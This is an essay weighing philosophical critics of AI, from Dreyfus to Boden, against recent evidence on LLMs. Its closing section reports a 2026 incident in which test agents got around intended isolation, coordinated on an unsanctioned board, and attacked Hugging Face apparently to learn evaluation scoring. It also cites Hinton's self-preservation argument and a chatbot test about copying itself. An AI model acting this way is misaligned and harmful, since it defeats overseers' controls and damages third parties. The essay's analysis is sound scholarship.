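In his 1992 argument about generalization, Dreyfus held that designers must build in a sense of what is reasonable for each context. LLM developers instead trained one loosely constrained network on an enormous variety of text, and it can now draft a contract, explain a joke or correct a program. This is strong evidence against his claim about designers, but it does not refute his underlying point that any set of examples fits many generalizations. The network still needed a human sense of what is reasonable, and it got that largely from what people had written.

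The same text also contains accidental regularities. Training a model to predict text favors any clue that improves the predictions, whether or not a person would think it relevant. Varied text removes many misleading clues, just as photographs taken in both kinds of weather would have helped in the tank story. But variety cannot remove a clue that holds throughout the training text, and testing the model on held-back text from the same source would not reveal the problem. A narrower form of the brothers' warning therefore still holds, because success on familiar material does not show how a model will respond when conditions change.

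Grouping contexts by what helps prediction can also produce categories unlike ours. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), published by Anthropic, describes a neuron in an open LLM that promotes the name "John" both in contexts about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in contexts about the writer of the fourth Gospel. A person sorting by subject would not put these together, but grouping them helps the model produce the right word.

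Developers have also found a way around the reward problem, which was that nobody can write a rule scoring every action in ordinary life. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a second network learns scores that fit their choices. In the usual version, if two answers score 2 and 0, people are expected to prefer the first about 88% of the time, by the same formula as in the attention example. The LLM then learns to produce answers that score well. In practice, the learned scores replace the written rule, because people can judge answers without stating the principles behind their judgments. But the score predicts what people will approve of, which can differ from what is appropriate, and the brothers could still say that people supplied the intelligence.

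In *What Can Computers Do Now?*, Schuering and Schmid (2024) examined hybrid AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules. They found it close to showing the abilities that Dreyfus denied to computers, but "in an almost imposter-type way". As evidence of common sense, they cited the ability of assistants such as Siri to report on local traffic or help book a flight. Those examples prove little, because programmers can prepare for such requests in advance. LLMs now provide much better examples. On ethics, Schuering and Schmid argued that a self-driving car that hits a pole to spare a person is carrying out a choice that someone programmed.

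They summarize Dreyfus as arguing that AI could never deliver common sense, contextual awareness, moral reasoning or emotions, which is too sweeping. He did write about the first two, but in 1965 he expressly set aside moral choice and love as topics for moralists and theologians. He asked how far a digital computer could show the simple intelligence of children and sometimes animals, in tasks such as reading sentences and recognizing patterns. He also left room for other kinds of machines, writing that significant progress on the harder tasks must await computers "of an entirely different sort", for which the brain was the only prototype. Neural networks take some inspiration from the brain, but they run on digital computers, so their success still counts against what he expected.

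### Do separately trained networks learn the same features?

The Dreyfus brothers proposed a test that compares the features of networks trained from different random starts. Some results from research on the inside of LLMs bear on this test, though the researchers had other aims.

Individual neurons are easier to understand than most researchers had believed. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata (2026) estimated from preliminary audits of the open LLM Qwen3-32B that about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) have one main job, and about 7% have two related jobs. He warns that the exact shares depend on how one counts weak activity and defines a single job. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable.

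In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion study of a related model, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the model's specialized parts. This raised its prediction error, or loss, by only 2.9%. Given a written description of a neuron, another model could distinguish passages on which the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) then tested 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons a model had to keep fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number kept per word grew about twentyfold.

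These results make it harder to maintain that a network's features are only names invented by an observer, but they are not the brothers' test. Cammarata's 90% describes the neurons of one network, and a second network could have equally clear neurons with different functions. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, and that its output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. They too compared layers of one model, not models trained separately.

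*Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) comes closer. It compares four language models trained in the same setting from different random starts, mapping how sensitive their parts are to different patterns of text. The maps show an "astonishing degree of universality" in large-scale structure. The study examined only one model closely, and it does not explain the remaining differences between the models. Like the groups of sounds in NETtalk, the result suggests that networks can share an overall organization without matching in every detail.

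Some apparently similar studies compare sparse autoencoders trained on the same LLM, instead of comparing different LLMs. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks an LLM's activity into separate features. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) reports that fewer than 4% of features matched between two autoencoders trained from different starting points. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), which used another matching procedure, the share was 91.8% for a set of 512 features and 54.5% for a set of 32,768. These figures measure how consistent the autoencoders are, and are only weak evidence of whether two LLMs learn the same things.

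Some evidence supports the brothers' caution about naming. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) applied autoencoders to a version of the language model GPT-2 whose connection strengths were still random. Descriptions of the resulting features could score well on an automated test, although the features did not recur when the researchers retrained the autoencoder. A description that scores well is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned anything. Tigges and colleagues have stronger evidence, because they also used descriptions to simulate neurons and repaired 73% of the recoverable damage from switching those neurons off.

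Even stable features would not be a theory in the brothers' sense, which also requires principles connecting features to responses. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, most of them representing related concepts. This is more orderly than the brothers expected, but it does not look much like a set of rules.

### What text-only models and robots show about the body

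Dreyfus thought that readers draw on their bodies to work out what "it" means in Lenat's sentences about Mary and the dog in the window. LLMs trained only on text can resolve such pronouns, so doing so does not require a body. These models are also a harder case for Dreyfus than Madeleine, the blind woman whom Sacks described, because they have neither feelings nor a body. Dreyfus could still reply that the people who wrote the text had bodies. That is true, but it makes embodiment a condition for producing the training text, whereas Dreyfus had made it a condition for learning to generalize as people do.

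Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, take a position between Dreyfus and those who think text is enough. They argue that intelligence needs grounding, a connection that gives symbols their meaning, but that something other than a body could also provide it. Their thought experiment describes an intelligent LLM agent in a digital environment. This can show only that bodiless intelligence is conceivable, and Dreyfus would have asked what could matter to such an agent.

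Robots pose a different problem, because they have to handle things as well as talk about them. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) discusses robot models such as OpenVLA and pi-0, which learn from camera images, instructions and recorded movements of real robots. This training gives them experience of movement, but they start from a model trained on text and images from the internet, so their concepts of "cup" or "gently" still come largely from that material. These robots learn in the opposite order from a child, who begins with bodily experience and acquires language later.

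Hoffmann and Patni (2025), in *Embodied AI in Machine Learning*, conclude that AI-powered robots are only "weakly embodied" and inherit some of the problems of symbolic AI. Developers needed recorded movements to teach the robots physical skill, which supports Dreyfus's view that such skill is more than knowledge expressed in words. But the recordings did not give the robots hunger, fatigue or pain, so to the extent that the robots succeed, they are evidence against his stronger claim that a machine must also share human needs.

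## Smith and others: calculation without judgment or concern

Some of Dreyfus's successors accept that neural networks perform well but deny that performance settles whether a machine is intelligent. Brian Cantwell Smith made the fullest case for this view in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), published three years before ChatGPT. Smith, who died in 2025, was a scientist at Xerox's research center in Palo Alto and later held a chair in AI at the University of Toronto. He expected AI to change the world as much as the Scientific Revolution had, but he argued that neither deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, nor any other method then proposed would lead to genuine intelligence. Smith thought more computing power would not help, Schrier notes in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence by Brian Cantwell Smith*, because the problem was how programs engage with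 the world.

In the abstract of a talk, *Reckoning and Judgment*, Smith distinguished reckoning, the kind of calculation computers excel at, from judgment, which is deliberation that suits the situation and is "grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action". He also called judgment dispassionate. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2026), in *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*, explains that he meant fair and open-minded, and that a person with judgment still cares about the world. For example, a program that calculates a credit score is reckoning, while a loan officer who sees that the score misrepresents an applicant and takes responsibility for overriding it is using judgment.

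### Finding objects in the world

Smith used "registration" to mean finding the world intelligible as objects with properties and relations. One of his examples, which Keer (2022) discusses in *Let’s try and understand Brian Cantwell Smith again*, is a group of islands. The number of islands depends on how large an outcrop must be to count as one, and the geography does not determine that size. Smith saw this as a fact about the world, which contains far more detail than any set of concepts can capture, so he considered dividing it into objects an achievement of intelligence.

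Symbolic AI programmers took this achievement for granted, since they supplied symbols for objects they had already picked out. Dreyfus had called the underlying belief the ontological assumption. Hauser's review of *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* illustrates the result with a program that might recommend boiling a patient's kidney to kill an infection. The program had only the symbols for kidneys and patients, without its programmers' knowledge of what they were.

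Smith credited deep learning with real progress here. A network that recognizes images starts from pixels and combines a vast number of weak correlations, so nobody has to divide the scene into objects beforehand. Its internal activity can also preserve distinctions that people have no words for. Smith thought much of this detail is lost when a network's output is a single label or credit score. He also doubted efforts to make networks explain their decisions, because the explanations would have to use the same coarse categories.

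Smith still denied that deep learning leads to genuine intelligence, because he thought such systems lacked concern for whether they were right. Dreyfus had argued that things matter to people because people have needs, emotions and a body. Haugeland, to whom Smith dedicated the book, complained more bluntly that computers "don't give a damn". Smith argued that a system must give a damn to register anything, that is, to take it as an object. The system must know that its representation could be wrong and that the world determines whether it is, and the difference between right and wrong must matter to it. "Wrong" here includes mistaking one object for another, as well as acting badly.

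Smith did not think that direct contact with the world was enough to meet this condition. Suppose a user tells a computer to copy a file to the USB stick in a certain slot, and someone swaps the stick just before the copying starts. The computer writes the file to the wrong stick and cannot grasp that anything has gone wrong, because it has no way to distinguish "whatever is in the slot" from the particular stick the user meant. For Smith, a system needs representations to keep track of things beyond its immediate contact, and it must hold those representations answerable to the things themselves. Smith differs here from Dreyfus, who emphasized skill that needs no inner model.

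### Can anyone test for judgment?

Researchers can test some of the abilities Smith describes, such as noticing that a description now fits a different object, correcting oneself when the evidence changes, or seeing that following a rule would be unjust. The USB example shows a limit of a simple copying command. A more capable program could, for instance, record the stick's serial number and, on learning of the swap, work out which stick the user had meant.

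Other parts of Smith's view of judgment describe something closer to a status. Smith required a system to be committed to its own existence and to the world, and to engage with the world authentically. If a machine passed every test and his defenders still said that nothing mattered to it, no behavior could show that it had judgment. Keer had a related difficulty with the book. Smith's account of how representations reach beyond the immediate situation seemed fairly specific, but Keer could not tell whether other parts described a mechanism or were placeholders for a future theory.

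Standing can still be important. A bystander who knows the law as well as a judge cannot pass sentence, because he does not hold the office and will not have to answer for the decision. But a lack of standing does not imply a lack of skill. Smith's argument therefore gives much stronger support to the claim that machines lack something people have than to any forecast of what machines will fail to do.

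Smith did not rule out artificial judgment. He wrote that nobody had begun to work out how to build it, but he expected people to live one day alongside "synthetic intelligent creatures". He also described judgment as a standard that human thinking should aspire to, which implies that people often fall short. Hauser asked what Smith would say about racism and sexism, which people had long before algorithms did. If many people reason without much judgment, a machine could match them in all intellectual work and still not meet Smith's standard for genuine intelligence.

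### Smith's two fears and Mitchell's defense

Smith feared that people would rely on reckoning in situations that require judgment. He also feared that they would be so impressed by reckoning that they would come to expect nothing more from human thought.

Smith's fear of misplaced reliance makes most sense if judgment is at least partly an ability. Otherwise a machine without judgment could make the same decisions as a wise person, and the loss would be that it could not take responsibility for them. A lawyer who commented on Mitchell's essay saw this fear coming true in court filings that cite cases AI had invented. Those filings show the danger of trusting a machine too much, but better accuracy or a routine check would prevent such errors without giving the machine any judgment. Smith's fear about human thought does not depend on what machines can do, because people could start to value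 only what is easy to calculate even if machines later acquired judgment.

Mitchell, who had known Smith for over 30 years, defended his argument at a symposium in his honor. She counts gold medals in mathematics competitions, complex code and fluent conversation as reckoning, and thinks his 2019 verdict on judgment "remains true today". She also thinks his point about registration applies especially to LLMs, because they receive the world "on a silver platter" through human text. People have already decided what counts as a cup, a debt or an insult, and LLMs learn from text that reflects those decisions.

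Mitchell illustrates what LLMs skip with a disagreement between Herbert Simon and Douglas Hofstadter, her doctoral supervisor. Simon held that everything of interest in thinking takes longer than 100 milliseconds, about the time a person needs to recognize their mother. Hofstadter believed that everything of interest happens in less time than that, in perception.

LLMs do get most of their concepts from people, as Mitchell says, but the origin of a concept does not determine what its user can do with it. Children also inherit most of their categories from other people, and they can still come to understand debts. Children can, however, check those categories against more than words. An LLM trained only on text has less to check them against, although one that can run programs or search for evidence can discover that a description was wrong. LLMs therefore depend on human registration, but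 it does not follow that they can never correct or extend it.

She also recalls a children's book in which *Sesame Street*'s Grover visits a museum that supposedly contains everything in the world. The last door, marked "Everything Else", leads outside. Mitchell argues that AI still cannot deal reliably with this "everything else". This is a claim about performance, so new results count for or against it. LLMs have produced new proofs, which shows that they can go beyond their training material, at least in mathematics, but not that they are reliable in ordinary life. Mitchell also claims that chatbots have no self for which anything is at stake. She offers this as her own view, and it is not a claim about performance.

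### Tacit knowledge and causes

Mitchell and Smith left open whether a future machine might have judgment. In *Why general artificial intelligence will not be realized*, Fjelland (2020) argued that human-level AI is impossible in principle, because computers do not grow up, belong to a culture or act in the world. He built on Dreyfus's point about unstated know-how, which Fjelland called tacit knowledge. He granted that AlphaGo had shown computers can handle tacit knowledge, since expert Go players often cannot explain why a position is good. But he thought this success applied only to an idealized world, unlike the one people live in.

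His evidence from the human world was a conversation with Mitsuku, a prize-winning chatbot. He asked whose hand he would be holding if he shook Mitsuku's hand. Mitsuku called the question dumb but could not explain why, which any child could do. This was fair evidence about Mitsuku, but LLMs have made it outdated. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, accept that people cannot distinguish ordinary conversations with LLMs from those with other people. Computers can evidently acquire tacit knowledge of human affairs.

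Fjelland's more original argument is about causes. A cause *C* makes its effect *E* more likely, which he wrote as *P(E|C) > P(E|not-C)*. But whenever that holds, *P(C|E) > P(C|not-E)* holds too, so we cannot tell from these probabilities alone which is the cause. A third factor might also produce both. To find out, Fjelland argued, someone must intervene by removing the suspected cause and seeing whether the effect disappears. He believed computers cannot do this because they are not in the world.

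One of his own examples weakens the argument. During a cholera epidemic in London, the physician John Snow found 315 deaths per 10,000 households among customers of one water company and 37 among customers of another. He compared households without changing anyone's water supply. People can learn a great deal about causes by combining observations with what they already know, and they write down what they learn.

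Computers can also intervene. The route-finding device that the Dreyfus brothers described chose a street and measured the result. An AI agent that changes one line of a program to see whether an error disappears does what Fjelland says causal knowledge requires. Computers still do not grow up in a culture, but Fjelland does not show that growing up in one is the only way to acquire general competence.

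### Relevance and care

In *The Metaphysics We Train*, the data scientist Heman Shakeri grants the engineering success that Fjelland doubted. But Shakeri thinks calculated relevance lacks care, Heidegger's term for the way people are concerned with their own lives and possibilities. Heidegger connected care with mortality, because choices are urgent for someone whose time is limited. Shakeri concludes that a model cannot care unless it "can rot".

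Shakeri finds the absence of care in the mathematics of attention, where giving more weight to one word means giving less to another. A transformer runs several such calculations in parallel, each with its own learned standard of relevance, but combines the results in a single set of numbers. Shakeri argues that this makes everything comparable with everything else, whereas some human values resist comparison. A model may assign 60% probability to one interpretation and 40% to another, but it cannot recognize that a situation calls for commitment instead.

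The mathematics does not support that conclusion. Numbers inside a network need not represent values that the network trades off, and a model can use weights that are comparable as numbers to write that two goods are not comparable. Shakeri describes the link between attention and Heidegger's ideas as an interpretation, not an identity, so the link cannot establish a limit on what transformers do.

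Shakeri's practical argument is that a system without care cannot question its goal. A medical program that minimizes costs, for example, may meet its goal by denying treatment to expensive patients. People also follow bad targets, but a manager who does so may feel uneasy, which can lead to a change. The argument describes a program with one fixed measure of success well. It fits LLMs less well, because an LLM can point out that minimizing costs is the wrong goal for a hospital. The LLM may not act on that criticism when its training rewards something else, but researchers can test whether it does.

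Shakeri calls the pursuit of human-level AI a category error, but this follows only if human-level AI must care as people do. A machine that matches people's intellectual work need not care that way unless the work requires it. The argument from mortality is also incomplete, because people care what happens to their children after they themselves die. An immortal being might care about others in the same way.

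### Making sense together

Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who has studied how people use machines since the 1980s, looks for what machines lack in the interaction between people. When one person asks for "the other one" and a friend reaches for the wrong cup, both can notice and correct the mistake. *Talk with Machines, Redux* (Suchman, 2021) described designers as trying to give machines grounds for behavior that others would find reasonable and responsive. *Why Computers Still Can't Chat* (Suchman, 2026) argues that the difference between people and machines has persisted from ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot, to the present. People create mutual understanding as they deal with whatever happens in a shared, open world, and she holds that no translation into digital input can capture this capacity.

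Some of what Suchman describes is visible in a chatbot's behavior. It can ask what a user meant, accept a correction and continue on the new understanding, but it can also miss a glance or hesitation that a friend would notice. A camera would let it catch only some of these cues. However, turning the world into signals cannot be the whole problem, because human eyes and ears do that too. The rest of Suchman's objection is that the chatbot does not share the situation whose outcome the conversation affects. This difference is real, but it does not prevent the conversation from being useful or intelligible.

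Barandiaran and Almendros, who compare ChatGPT to a talking library, offer an explanation of how such a conversation can work. People often fill in the other side of a conversation with someone absent, as when they imagine a friend's reply. ChatGPT's replies come from outside, but the user still supplies the sense that a partner means them. On their account, the user really experiences a conversation, although only the user has intentions of their own.

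### Competence without agency

Barandiaran and Almendros take a middle position between those who see LLMs as minds and those who dismiss them as parrots. They set three conditions for an autonomous agent and illustrate them with a bacterium swimming toward sugar:

- Individuality: the agent produces and maintains itself. A bacterium makes its own components and membrane, whereas people build and maintain an LLM.
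- Normativity: its own survival makes some things good or bad for it. Sugar sustains the bacterium and poison destroys it, whereas an LLM's standards come from its training.
- Interactional asymmetry: the agent is the source of what it does. The bacterium steers itself, whereas an LLM responds to a prompt. Tools, memory and the ability to feed its output back into itself let an LLM meet this condition in part.

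There are reasons for these conditions, but they make life, or something much like it, part of the definition of agency. Barandiaran and Almendros allow that a network of habits can also sustain itself, and if it can, a mind does not need metabolism. They leave open whether some variation on current designs could come closer to meeting the conditions.

Their positive account is more useful for judging competence. Human writing records people's purposes, so training on it gives LLMs "purpose-structured" abilities, and further training keeps the results within bounds that people find acceptable. A task such as writing a letter can then be an action when a person does it and a mere operation when a machine does. The machine does not need a purpose of its own to do the task competently.

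*Sense-Making Reconsidered* presents the same issue as a dilemma for theories that tie language to the perspective of a living being. It argues that either LLMs can have such a perspective without a living body, or they can command language without that perspective. Barandiaran and Almendros in effect choose the second answer. Either way, the older claim that only a living being could talk as LLMs do is false.

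They were less sure about long tasks, because small errors accumulate when nobody corrects them. If each step has an independent 98% chance of success, a 50-step task succeeds only about 36% of the time (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36). An agent that notices and repairs its mistakes can do much better. Barandiaran and Almendros asked whether a system could complete long tasks efficiently without genuine agency. An incident in 2026 bears directly on that question.

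### Do machines have to care to be dangerous?

The British philosopher Margaret Boden offered a reassuring version of the argument from concern. Mitchell quotes her remark that robots won't take over because they "couldn't care less". In *Robot says: Whatever* (2018), Boden argues that the obstacle to all-powerful AI is that computers cannot have needs, cravings or desires. *Margaret Boden, Philosopher of Artificial Intelligence, Dies at 88* (2025) quotes her as saying that a computer's goals "are empty of feeling". A reply, *meh bots* (2018), accepts that no computer then had human motives but finds no convincing account of why computers could not have them.

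Even if Boden was right about feeling, her conclusion does not follow without the further premise that only a being with feelings would try to gain control. A chess program takes its opponent's queen without feeling anything about winning. Quanta Magazine's *Why do we tell ourselves scary stories about AI* (2026) reports a similar argument from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, that any sufficiently intelligent agent will see that it must survive to achieve the goals people gave it, and will therefore adopt survival as a goal. Hinton also said that chatbots "want to survive like we do", which goes beyond this argument. In the test that prompted the remark, the testers had told a chatbot to pursue its goal at all costs and had described how it might copy itself.

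In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two researchers from METR, an organization that evaluates AI, investigated with a contractor from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate were communicating on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, which lasted several days. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored, not to steal the answers. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) reported that the agents worked together to pursue goals that none could have achieved alone.

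The case undermines Boden's reassurance whether or not the agents cared about anything. If they didn't, they were still able to coordinate a harmful attack, and if they did, she was wrong about what computers lack. If Barandiaran and Almendros are right about the conditions for agency, the case also answers the question they left open, because these agents carried out a long and complicated operation without meeting those conditions.

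The break-in fits Smith's worry about powerful reckoning without commitment to the world, and Shakeri's description of systems absorbed in a measure of success. It was not an attempt to take over the world, and it does not show that the agents wanted anything in Boden's sense. METR's account of their motive explains what organized their behavior, but a goal can organize behavior without any feeling behind it. The agents' interest in the score also does not prove that they lacked concern, since a student who cheats on an exam is interested in the score too and still cares about many other things.

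Harvey (2024) applied Boden's reasoning to the risk of human extinction and suggested that only the people who use AI might be to blame, because the tools have no motivations of their own. People created the conditions for the attack by choosing the tests and safeguards, but the agents got around the isolation OpenAI had intended, so the danger did not depend on a user who wanted to harm Hugging Face. If the agents did not care about anything, they also had no concern for Hugging Face that might have restrained them.
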